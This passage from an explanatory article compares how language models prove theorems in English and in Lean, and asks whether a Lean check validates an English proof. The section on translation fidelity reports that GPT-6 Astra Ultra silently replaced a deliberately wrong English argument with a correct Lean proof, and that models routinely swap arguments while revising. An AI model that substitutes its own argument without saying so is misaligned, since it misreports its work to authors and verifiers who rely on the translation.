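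Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored 89.3% without a format and 88.7% with the long template. When Fan later repeated one test of that template twice, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% originally. Fan attributes the drop to changes in how Anthropic was running the model, because the other conditions stayed stable. That may be right, but the drop makes it less certain that the template doesn't hurt Sonnet's performance.

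Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on 133 problems from the AIME, an American school contest, and 91.0% when it had to use JSON. The difference is only seven problems and could be chance. With extended thinking, which lets the model reason before answering, it scored 94.7% in JSON.

The most recent results, from October 2026, are more favourable to constrained decoding. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. The constrained scores generally matched or exceeded the unconstrained ones, as their proof predicts for final answers.

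Some of these improvements came from making answers easier to check rather than from better reasoning. On school word problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 0% in JSON without constrained decoding and 86.7% with it. The scoring program could read only 0.2% of the unconstrained answers and marked the rest wrong, whatever they contained. In other cases, the constraint changed an answer such as 28.00 to 28, the format the program required.

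Restricting the reasoning had less predictable effects. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on the 2026 AIME by 6.6 points. Their proof doesn't cover restrictions on reasoning, because these can exclude good arguments along with bad ones.

This is a problem for proofs because the reasoning is the answer. Letting a model think freely first should still help it find an argument, but putting that argument into a restricted form is much harder than copying a number into a field. The model has to restate every step, and it can drop an assumption or change a claim.

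## Is it easier for a model to prove a theorem in English or in Lean?

In 2025, language models proved far more theorems in English than in Lean. The best systems have since almost closed the gap on contest problems. They let a model run its Lean proof, read the errors and try again, sometimes hundreds of times. Models that must write a whole Lean proof without seeing errors still do far worse than in English.

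### The same problems in both languages

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct English proofs for almost 83% of 114 problems from PutnamBench, a collection that also states each problem in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues compared this result with that of Goedel-Prover-V2, the best Lean model they considered, which solved less than 19%. Both models received the final answer wherever a problem had one.

Gemini had one attempt at each problem. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 of PutnamBench's 672 problems (13%) with 184 attempts at each, according to the January 2026 rankings reprinted in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). A problem counts as solved if any attempt passes, which is fair in Lean because the kernel checks each proof.

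Gemini and Goedel are different models, so the gap could come from the models as well as the languages. The judges also allowed minor omissions, which Lean never does. But general models weren't good at Lean either. In the same rankings, GPT-5 solved 28 problems (4%) when allowed ten tool calls.

*MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models in English and Lean on 200 theorems from mathematical analysis, the study of limits, continuity and integrals. Half are undergraduate exercises and half are from exams for doctoral students. The models had one attempt at each theorem in English and 32 in Lean.

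| Model | Undergraduate, English | Undergraduate, Lean | Doctoral, English | Doctoral, Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90% | 1% | 75% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66% | 1% | 42% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 graded the English proofs, so these scores are probably too high. If it accepted 91% of correct proofs and 38% of wrong ones, as GPT-5.2 Pro did on university proofs, about 70 of GLM-5.1's 100 doctoral proofs would be correct rather than 75. The gap between English and Lean would still be very large.

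The Lean scores are low partly because the models wrote each proof in one go, apparently without Lean's error messages. With eight attempts at each theorem, GPT-5.5 proved only 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones. It does far better when it can use the error messages to repair its proofs.

### Two approaches at the 2025 Olympiad

OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with English proofs, and each scored 35 out of 42. Harmonic, a start-up, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, each combined a model with Lean. Harmonic posted Lean proofs for five of the six problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes the performance of ByteDance's Seed-Prover as worth a silver medal.

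Harmonic solved as many problems as the two gold medallists, but its conditions may have been easier. OpenAI's model worked from the official problem statements, under the contest's time limits. When Meiburg shared Harmonic's proofs on a forum for Lean users (*Harmonic*, 2025), another user, Joseph Myers, asked whether Harmonic had given its system the answers. Harmonic's video seemed to show a file that included an answer.

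Who writes the Lean statement matters for problems that ask the contestant to find something. Before anyone can work on "Find all integers n for which n² is odd" in Lean, someone has to turn it into a statement to prove, such as "n² is odd exactly when n is odd". If a person writes that statement, the model no longer has to find the answer.

Working in English avoids this translation and lets a model use any published result, whether or not it exists in Lean. The case for Lean is that its proofs are much easier to trust. According to the Scientific American article, a mathematician reading a machine-checked result needs to understand only the terms in the theorem's statement. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, written before the 2025 contest, adds that Lean's checking might make it easier to scale up AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean system, much as reinforcement learning had improved programs that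 play Go. However, Google DeepMind won its 2025 gold medal with proofs written in English.

### Why stricter rules didn't make it easier

Lean rejects invalid steps, but it doesn't show a model which valid step to take. It also adds the task of translation. Pu and colleagues looked at the models' working and found that the models usually developed an informal proof first and then translated it into Lean. A model could therefore fail in Lean even after finding the right argument.

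The translation is hard partly because models have been trained on few formal proofs. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest collection of formal proofs in 2022, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, was under 0.6 gigabytes. Vastly more mathematical text is available in English. Results in *MA-ProofBench* hint that this scarcity of formal proofs matters. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model whose training included many Lean proofs, solved 4% of the undergraduate theorems in 32 attempts, compared with 1% for the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

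Lean proofs also have to include the routine steps that a human reader would fill in. In Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the Lean proof for the first problem is 652 lines long and proves 23 separate theorems. The proof for the third problem is 1,333 lines long.

Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, supplies many standard results, but a model has to identify which results it contains and give their exact names. *MathAdv* (2026) found that models sometimes invented plausible library names. Mathlib also lacks some results. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a study of 1,966 algebra exercises, reports that when Mathlib had no definition for something, every model resorted to guessing names that Lean didn't recognise.

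The First Proof referees found that models invent theorems in English too. A reader may miss an invented theorem, but Lean rejects a proof that cites one. Some of the gap between the two languages therefore comes from Lean's stricter checking, and some English proofs that pass would fail under an equally strict grader.

Finally, a model has to keep track of the exact proof state. Asperti and colleagues define this as the list of goals still to prove, each with the assumptions available for it. In the Lean proof about odd squares, after `use` the remaining goal is

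n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

and the assumption `hk` says that n = 2k + 1. A model might now write `ring`, because only algebra remains. That would fail, because `ring` doesn't look at `hk` and so treats n and k as unrelated. The model must first use `rw [hk]` to replace n. In English, "expanding gives the result" would be enough.

Lean's conventions can also make a familiar statement false. For whole numbers from 0 upwards, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 rather than 2. Varambally and colleagues list this rule among the common reasons an intermediate claim is unprovable. Pu and colleagues found that, in analysis, models often confused ordinary real numbers with a type used for measurements such as area, which excludes negative numbers but includes infinity.

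### What Lean gives in return

A model can make a thousand bad attempts in Lean without much harm, because the kernel will reject them. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 28%,

and with 500 attempts it is over 99%. In English, someone still has to find the correct proof among the failures, and when correct proofs are this rare, even a grader that is right 90% of the time accepts mostly wrong ones.

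Real attempts aren't independent, so repetition helps less than this. GPT-5.5 made 800 attempts at the 100 undergraduate theorems in *MA-ProofBench*, and 52 succeeded. If every attempt had the same 6.5% chance of success, we would expect it to solve about 42 theorems. It actually solved 16, because the successes were concentrated on the easier ones.

Lean's error messages help a model more than retrying blindly does. They show where a proof failed and what remains to be proved, so the model can keep the parts that work. The model can also test an outline before proving the details, by writing `sorry` in place of each missing proof. Lean then checks whether the theorem would follow if those steps were proved.

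Lean's check can also serve as an automatic training reward for any number of proofs. Asperti and colleagues note that the reward can depend on whether each tactic was valid, as well as whether the whole proof succeeded.

### Draft, sketch and prove

A model can use English and a formal language together. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2022 with a method called Draft, Sketch, and Prove. They used Isabelle rather than Lean, mainly because it had a large collection of proofs and the automated prover Sledgehammer.

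One of their examples is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The method has three stages:

1. **Draft.** A person or a model writes an informal proof. Here, the square (a − 5/28)² is at least 0. Multiplying it out, and then by 28, gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0. Since 25/28 is less than 1, it follows that 28a² − 10a + 1 ≥ 0.
2. **Sketch.** A language model turns the draft into a series of formal claims, without proving them.
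3. **Prove.** Sledgehammer and 11 common tactics try to prove each claim.

A shortened version of the sketch looks roughly like this, with each gap marked:

```
have c1: (a - 5/28)^2 = a^2 - (10/28)*a + (5/28)^2    [gap]
have c2: 0 ≤ a^2 - (10/28)*a + (5/28)^2               [gap]
have c5: 0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 25/28                    [gap]
show     0 ≤ 28*a^2 - 10*a + 1                        [gap]
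```

The automated prover doesn't have to think of completing the square. It only has to get from each line to the next.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 244 school contest problems from the miniF2F benchmark. The automated prover alone solved 20.9% of them. With human drafts and up to 100 sketches per problem, the method solved 39.3%. With drafts from the language model Minerva, it solved 38.9%. A draft can help even if it is incorrect, as long as it leads to a useful sketch.

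The informal draft accounts for only 5.3 of the 18.4 percentage points of improvement. When the model wrote sketches without a draft, the success rate was 34.0%, so the other 13.1 points came from breaking the theorem into formal claims.

### Splitting the gaps again

Draft, Sketch, and Prove fails if the prover leaves even one gap unfilled. *Hilbert*, the 2025 system from Varambally and colleagues, deals with this by splitting difficult gaps into smaller ones.

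Hilbert first has a specialised Lean model try the whole theorem four times. If that fails, a general model searches Mathlib for relevant results, writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean sketch with `sorry` marking the gaps. The specialised model then tries to fill each gap. If it can't, the general model assesses whether the claim is true and, if so, tries to prove it using Lean's error messages. Hilbert treats any remaining gap as a new theorem and repeats the process.

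On miniF2F, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone proved 49.1% of the problems in Lean with 16,384 attempts at each, while Hilbert, using the same general model, proved 99.2%. Hilbert also proved 462 of the 660 problems then in PutnamBench (70.0%), using models that included Gemini 2.5. That is fairly close to the 83% that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved in English on the smaller sample, but Hilbert needed far more computation. The January 2026 rankings list it at an average of 1,840 attempts per problem.

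In *MathCoPilot* (2026), writing in English first still raised the pass rate for Lean proofs by 14 percentage points for a Gemini and a GPT model and by 19 for Claude Opus. The test had only 21 problems, so these gains amount to three or four extra proofs per model. The English step didn't help with integrals, sequences or series. On one integral, all three models found the correct method in English, but each left a `sorry` in its Lean proof.

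### How far has the gap closed?

Lean systems now solve nearly every problem on PutnamBench. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) connects general models to Lean with a simple program that doesn't prompt them to write a draft or a sketch. The model edits a Lean file and receives the errors and remaining goals after every edit. When it submits a proof, a separate checker compares it with the original theorem. If the proof fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

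| System | Problems solved | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 672 (4%) | one attempt, ten tool calls |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 of 672 (13%) | 184 attempts |
| Hilbert | 462 of 660 (70%) | about 1,840 attempts |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 | 598 of 672 (89%) | one long attempt, about $1.08 per problem |
| GPT-5.5 in h1 | 670 of 672 (99.7%) | one long attempt |
| Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 (100%) | about $74 per problem |

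Logical Intelligence, which makes Aleph, reported the figures for it in *Aleph Prover*. Moalla and colleagues give 670 as the total number of solvable problems, so the two groups may have used different versions of the last two statements.

A single attempt here can involve far more work than one in English. Across all the benchmarks in *h1*, the longest successful attempts took as many as 1,123 rounds of summarising and starting again, or 95 hours of work. Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better models and some from this extra effort, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

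Results also depend on the details of the program around the model. On 100 Putnam problems, Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in another simple program but better in h1 on the same budget. Elaborate planning seems to matter less than it used to. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved one more problem than Goedel-Architect and cost less per problem ($1.08 compared with $1.47). Goedel-Architect starts from English proofs and assigns separate agents to prove the lemmas.

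Models may have learned some solutions to old Putnam problems, which are online, but Lean systems have also done well on new problems. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that its system received the 2025 Putnam problems from an official proctor as each part of the exam began. The system solved all 12 in Lean, eight of them within the exam time. GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 later solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad in one run each.

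Beyond contest problems, Lean systems are less reliable and the gap is harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 proved 90 of 100 advanced algebra problems but only 14 of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral exams. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) tested seven models inside existing Lean projects about research mathematics, and the best completed about one proof in four. The models included gpt-oss-120b and a model with 27 billion parameters, so stronger ones might do considerably better.

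### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The largest Lean proof so far is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in a 129-page paper in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days in August 2026, a job people had expected to take years.

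The Lean proof contains about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines, or about 100,000 lines for every page of Wiles's paper. That ratio exaggerates how much detail Lean requires, because the agents had to prove earlier results that Wiles could cite but Mathlib lacked. About 2.5 million of the lines are also program-generated boilerplate.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of how the theorems depend on each other and describes each theorem in ordinary language. The map let the agents work on separate theorems in parallel and find results that other agents had already proved.

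According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement. The agents had a published account of Wiles's argument to follow, and they adapted 106 files from two earlier Lean projects. Two independent programs checked the finished proof, but most of the code is not yet ready to be added to Mathlib.

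Informal reasoning was still important. Before working on a statement, the agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false ones early. For instance, one agent checked that the point (5, 9) lies on the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15 by computing 81 + 9 = 90 on the left and 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90 on the right. Testing a claim this way takes much less work than trying to prove a false one in Lean.

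### Translating a proof and finding one

The Fermat project shows that models can translate a very long proof into Lean, but not that they could have found it. Anthropic describes the checking as the new part of the project, in contrast to recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics.

Moalla and colleagues' results show how much harder it is to find a new proof. They drew problems from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures written in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 78 of 100 conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. The team's system settled eight of 236 conjectures listed as open, or about 3%. The settled conjectures are probably easier, and some of their solutions may have been in the training data. But both sets were in Lean, so the language can't explain the difference.

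Lean may also help models find new proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote Lean versions of many of its recent results while it was still working on the proofs. Claude appeared to use the unfinished versions to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation.

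## Does a machine-checked translation show that the English proof is right?

A machine-checked Lean translation doesn't show that the English proof is right, because the Lean proof may use a different argument. The check shows that the theorem written in Lean is true. If that theorem means the same as the English one, the English theorem is true too, but its English proof can still be wrong.

Researchers call machine translation from informal mathematics into a formal language autoformalisation. A translation is faithful if it means the same as the English it came from. When a company announces that Lean has checked a proof, it may be making any of three claims:

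- Lean has accepted a proof of the formal theorem.
- The formal theorem means the same as the English theorem.
- The English argument is valid.

Lean's kernel can confirm only the first of these.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Suppose someone translates the theorem about odd squares into Lean but mistakenly lets k be a fraction. The symbol ℚ stands for the fractions.

```
def odd (a : ℤ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℚ, (a : ℚ) = 2 * k + 1

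theorem odd_square (n : ℤ) (hn : odd n) : odd (n ^ 2) :=
  ⟨((n : ℚ) ^ 2 - 1) / 2, by push_cast; ring⟩
```

The line that begins with `theorem` is the same as in the correct version, and the proof is valid. But because k can be a fraction, every integer counts as "odd", including 4, so the theorem proves nothing about odd numbers. The proof never uses the assumption `hn`, which is a clue that something is wrong. With this definition, Lean would also accept a proof that the square of every even integer is "odd".

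### A wrong proof with a correct translation

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of a true theorem with a deliberately wrong English proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are at least 0. At x = 0, that product is −1, but the original expression is 1.

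When asked to write this argument in Lean, GPT-6 Astra Ultra returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted this proof might think the English proof was right.

In another example, the model replaced a correct English proof with a different one in Lean. The theorem is about symmetric tables of numbers, such as the one with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). If we multiply such a table by itself, the sum of the result's diagonal entries can't be negative. The English proof first changes coordinates so that every entry off the diagonal is zero, which leaves 3 and −1 on the diagonal here, and then adds their squares to get 9 + 1 = 10. The Lean proof instead adds the squares of all the original entries, 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10.

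The usual procedure makes such substitutions likely. A model writes a Lean proof, using the English one as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the two arguments, and if the English proof is wrong, the model can get Lean to accept a proof only by departing from the English one.

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish proof translation from full-text translation. In proof translation, the model is given a faithful Lean statement of the theorem and succeeds if Lean accepts any complete proof of it. In full-text translation, the model must preserve the meaning of every definition, theorem and proof in a paper or book. Only full-text translation can show whether the English argument is valid, and it is much harder.

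Published human proofs can be wrong in the same way. When Axiom Math put the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The errors were minor and correctable, so Axiom could still complete the proof.

### How much should a Lean proof raise our confidence?

Bastounis and colleagues write that a correct formal proof gives no information about whether the English proof is correct. This is logically right, but a Lean proof can still make it more likely that the English proof is valid.

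Suppose that out of 100 manuscripts, 85 have valid proofs, 10 have flawed proofs of true theorems, and 5 have false theorems. A system translates every theorem faithfully and then finds Lean proofs for 90% of the manuscripts with valid proofs. It also repairs 90% of the flawed ones, but it can't prove a false theorem. The share of accepted manuscripts with valid English proofs is

76.5 / (76.5 + 9) ≈ 89%,

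compared with 85% before the check. If the system could repair only 30% of the flawed proofs, the share would be 76.5/79.5, or 96%. A system that is better at repairing proofs therefore gives weaker evidence about the English.

### The two Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions always stay smooth was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open problems chosen in 2000. In 2026, OpenAI released an English proof and a Lean proof that they don't. CodeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler* reproduces OpenAI's description of the Lean theorems. For every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and smooth outside forces for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. OpenAI proved this both for fluid filling all of space, where it considered only solutions with bounded energy, and for flows that repeat in space.

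Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two proofs and found that they differ. One mismatch concerns the equation Nφ = F, where φ is unknown, F is a known smooth function on a two-dimensional surface, and N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The English paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

Both proofs write F as a sum of waves. In the English proof, the four extra derivatives make a wave of frequency k smaller by a factor of about (1 + |k|)⁴. Solving for φ gives back one factor of 1 + |k|, so the waves shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like

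1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + …,

which is finite. The Lean proof makes the waves shrink like the fourth power instead of the third, which takes one more derivative.

The other mismatch is in a step towards showing that two solutions must be identical. Let B measure the size of the difference between their velocities in a region of size R, and let A measure how sharply that difference varies. Each proof puts an upper limit on an effect of the pressure, where C is a constant:

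- **English:** (C/R) × [(B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- **Lean:** C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

The last terms match once the English one is multiplied by 1/R, but only the Lean bound involves A. The English proof cites a published theorem here, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact that requires an extra derivative, which introduces A. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the English one holds only at almost every moment.

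These mismatches don't cast doubt on the main theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't use the English versions of the two bounds, but they mean that Lean hasn't checked those versions. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They don't claim that the English proof is wrong, but they want it to go through ordinary peer review.

They found the mismatches with help from GPT-6 Astra Ultra, which they asked to look for mistranslations. A leading request like that can produce false alarms, but they also print the relevant Lean code and trace the differences through it. They have less evidence about OpenAI's related proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but after a preliminary look they predict that it also has substantial mistranslations.

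OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply. It describes the Lean files as formalisations of the "results" in its papers, which doesn't imply that the Lean and English arguments match. Readers can easily miss that distinction. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had certified the proof in Lean, "which all but guarantees its correctness", but this is true only of the Lean proof.

### A translation problem harder than the halting problem

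Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate mathematics faithfully. In their proof, a hypothetical author defines n as the smallest whole number for which a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and r is undefined. A faithful translator would therefore have to refuse to translate the claim. But a model could translate "smallest" with the Lean function `sInf`, which returns 0 for an empty set. Then n is 0, r is 1, and Lean accepts the claim that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

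To refuse in the right cases, it would have to determine whether n exists, and no program can always do that for complicated equations. This is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop.

To guess whether a program halts, we can run it for longer and longer, guessing "no" until it stops and "yes" after that. The guess is eventually right, but if the program never stops, we never learn that "no" was final. Mathematicians would say that the guesses reach the answer in one limit.

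Finding out whether n exists takes two nested limits. First we consider only values of n up to 10, say, and search for solutions among larger and larger numbers until our guess settles. Then we repeat this for values of n up to 100, 1,000 and so on. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem couldn't always answer this question. The proof works for equations with at least nine unknowns besides n, because such equations can encode any computer program. The question then becomes whether a given program runs forever on at least one input.

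The Solvability Complexity Index is the number of nested limits needed to solve a problem. It is 1 for the halting problem and 2 for the existence of n. Bastounis and colleagues construct versions with an index of 3, 4 or any higher number by adding alternations of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n. No fixed number of limits is enough for all of these versions, so the index of the whole problem is infinite.

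### How far does the impossibility proof reach?

The impossibility proof applies to a translator that must handle every possible text and always return either a faithful translation or a correct refusal, so it doesn't rule out one that may answer "I don't know" or ask the author whether n exists. A translator could also write the theorem as "if such an n exists, then…". That may be weaker than what the author meant, but it makes the assumption explicit.

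The same limit applies to any human translator who follows a fixed procedure. Theorem proving has a similar limit. No program can decide the truth of every mathematical statement, but mathematicians still prove particular ones. Similarly, we can't infer from the result how often models mistranslate the texts that mathematicians actually write.

Many important theorems are short enough for a person to compare the two versions. For example, Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that a formal version passed in November 2026. The theorem itself takes only two lines in Lean:

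```
theorem ternary_goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : Odd n) (h : 5 < n) :
    ∃ p q r : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ r.Prime ∧ n = p + q + r
```

Someone who knows a little Lean can check this in a few minutes, provided that the library defines "odd" and "prime" correctly. A similar example is one of OpenAI's October results, a 199-page paper showing that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement has nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake.

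Reading the statement this way can establish that the theorem is true. It doesn't help with the hundreds of pages of argument.

### When the English claims more than Lean proved

A paper usually contains more claims than its main theorem. OpenAI revised one of its October manuscripts for this reason. The manuscript is about a conjecture of Simon Donaldson's, often called "tamed implies compatible", which concerns two structures on a four-dimensional space. One structure, J, turns each direction v into another direction, Jv. The other, ω, assigns a number to each pair of directions. J is tamed by ω if ω(v, Jv) is positive for every nonzero v. It is compatible with ω if, in addition, applying J to both directions in a pair never changes the number. Donaldson asked whether a J tamed by some ω must be compatible with some ω, possibly a different one.

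OpenAI had formalized its main result in Lean, but it still had to change a stronger claim in the prose. The Lean proof did not cover that claim, so it could not rule out an error in it.

A newer example has a similar gap. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, meaning a different notion of which functions on it are smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof of this counterexample. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but OpenAI also claims in its six manuscripts that there are infinitely many such spaces, and this larger claim still depends on the English proofs.

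### Checking that a translation is faithful

The most direct check is for an expert to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on. Small test cases also help. With the faulty definition of "odd", Lean will correctly prove that 3 is odd, but it will also prove that 4 is odd. Theorems that need more new definitions require more reading and testing.

Another method is back-translation, in which a model or a person turns the Lean version into English and compares it with the original. This can also fail if a model translates the faulty theorem by its name and ignores the definition. It will then write "The square of an odd integer is odd", which matches the original. Bastounis and colleagues point out that back-translation itself needs to be checked for fidelity.

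Experts can also write their own formal statement and check whether the proof satisfies it. A committee of physicists did this with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory from particle physics, exists mathematically. The committee wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that OpenAI had constructed the theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

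None of these checks of the theorem shows that the English argument is valid. Someone still has to read the argument or compare it with the Lean proof step by step. In another recent case, Boris Alexeev at OpenAI formally proved a version of a theorem by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that this made mathematicians confident in the statement, but that work on understanding Alpöge's proof and its connection to the formal one had "just begun". The mathematician Phillip Engel convinced himself by doing the necessary computations.

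Some mathematicians want to study a proof themselves even when they don't doubt the theorem. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

### How often are translations wrong?

There are few reliable error rates, and the worst results come from full-text translation. In May 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon found serious mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues quote one of them, Jack McCarthy, who examined a book for which Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements and found that none of them was accurate. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry book, for which Meta reported about 60%, and found that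 the successes were exactly the results already in Lean's library.

These are forum users' assessments of two books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26, but they show that the number of declarations Lean accepts can be an almost useless measure of fidelity. Meta also checked fidelity, mainly with other AI models, which evidently missed the same kinds of mistakes.

More recent projects have done much better. Quanta Magazine reports that experts accepted Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and were satisfied with Axiom's translations, which include a large online textbook of algebraic geometry. But the magazine does not report how many errors remain. OpenAI's October release has no published error rate either.

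Most tests use tidy English proofs, so they may overstate how well models handle drafts. AI-Radar describes a test of seven recent models on altered versions of proofs from two collections of problems. When the researchers reworded a proof without changing its meaning, every model produced correct translations less consistently. When they changed a number, a symbol or a step, the models usually failed to carry the change into Lean. AI-Radar's summary gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how large either effect was.

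GPT-6 Astra Ultra did the same thing when it corrected the factorisation in the wrong proof about x³ − x² − x + 1. The correction helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but an author looking for the mistake in a draft needs the model to keep the wrong step and report that Lean rejects it.

Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) note in *FormalScience* that physics has specialised notation that current models still struggle to translate. Their system keeps a person involved in the translation.

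## Do models understand the proofs they write, and do people learn from them?

Recent models can do much of what we would take as a sign of understanding in a student, but nobody has settled whether they keep track of an argument internally. How much people learn from a model's proof depends heavily on the proof. One from December 2026 fits on five pages, while the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November has about 17 million lines of Lean, and mathematicians are still working out how its argument works.

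### What understanding lets someone do

Understanding is hard to observe, so researchers test for the abilities it makes possible. Someone who understands a proof can adapt it to a new problem, explain why a step is needed, notice when a similar statement is false, and follow the same argument when the names in it are changed.

The classic proof that √2 is irrational shows what this involves:

> Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor. Then p² = 2q², so 2 divides p², and hence 2 divides p. Write p = 2r. Then q² = 2r², so 2 divides q too, a contradiction.

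The proof that √3 is irrational can't work for √4, because √4 is 2. It fails at the step "hence 4 divides p", since 4 divides 2² but not 2. The step works for √3 because a prime that divides p² always divides p. The step also fails for √8, since 8 divides 4² but not 4, but √8 is still irrational because it equals 2√2. Someone who has only memorised the proof can't tell these cases apart.

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, recall that early models consistently proved that √2 is irrational but often failed to do the same for √3, √8 and √23. Experts who tested GPT-4 disagreed about its abilities. Konstantine Arkoudas concluded from a set of mostly logic puzzles that it couldn't reason, while Wenda Li found that it could correctly judge whether weakening an assumption would break a proof. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and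 Tanswell and Berg accept that newer models do much better.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models adapt by asking them to solve contest problems with a specified technique. GPT-5.6 Sol did best. But the techniques came from published human solutions, so a model could sometimes succeed by recalling the solution.

### Arithmetic with the names removed

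Here is a puzzle about made-up objects. Every object is either *blick* or the result of applying *frum* to another object, and there are two rules:

- x ⋆ blick = x
- x ⋆ frum(y) = frum(x ⋆ y)

The task is to prove that blick ⋆ x = x for every x. The first rule gives blick ⋆ blick = blick. If the claim holds for y, then blick ⋆ frum(y) = frum(blick ⋆ y) = frum(y), so it also holds for frum(y). By induction, it holds for every x.

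The theorem that 0 + x = x can be disguised by writing "blick" for 0, "frum" for "add one" and ⋆ for +. A model that relies on having seen many proofs about addition should find the disguised version harder.

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, ran this kind of test on the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds up arithmetic from basic axioms. Li's Obfuscated Natural Number Game scrambles the names of definitions, operations and theorems, in versions ranging from the original names to completely random ones. Five models each tried 68 problems in six versions, five times per version, for a total of 2,040 attempts per model. The models received the definitions, the earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics, but no error messages from Lean.

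The table shows how likely differences in success rate at least as large as those observed would be if the scrambling had no effect.

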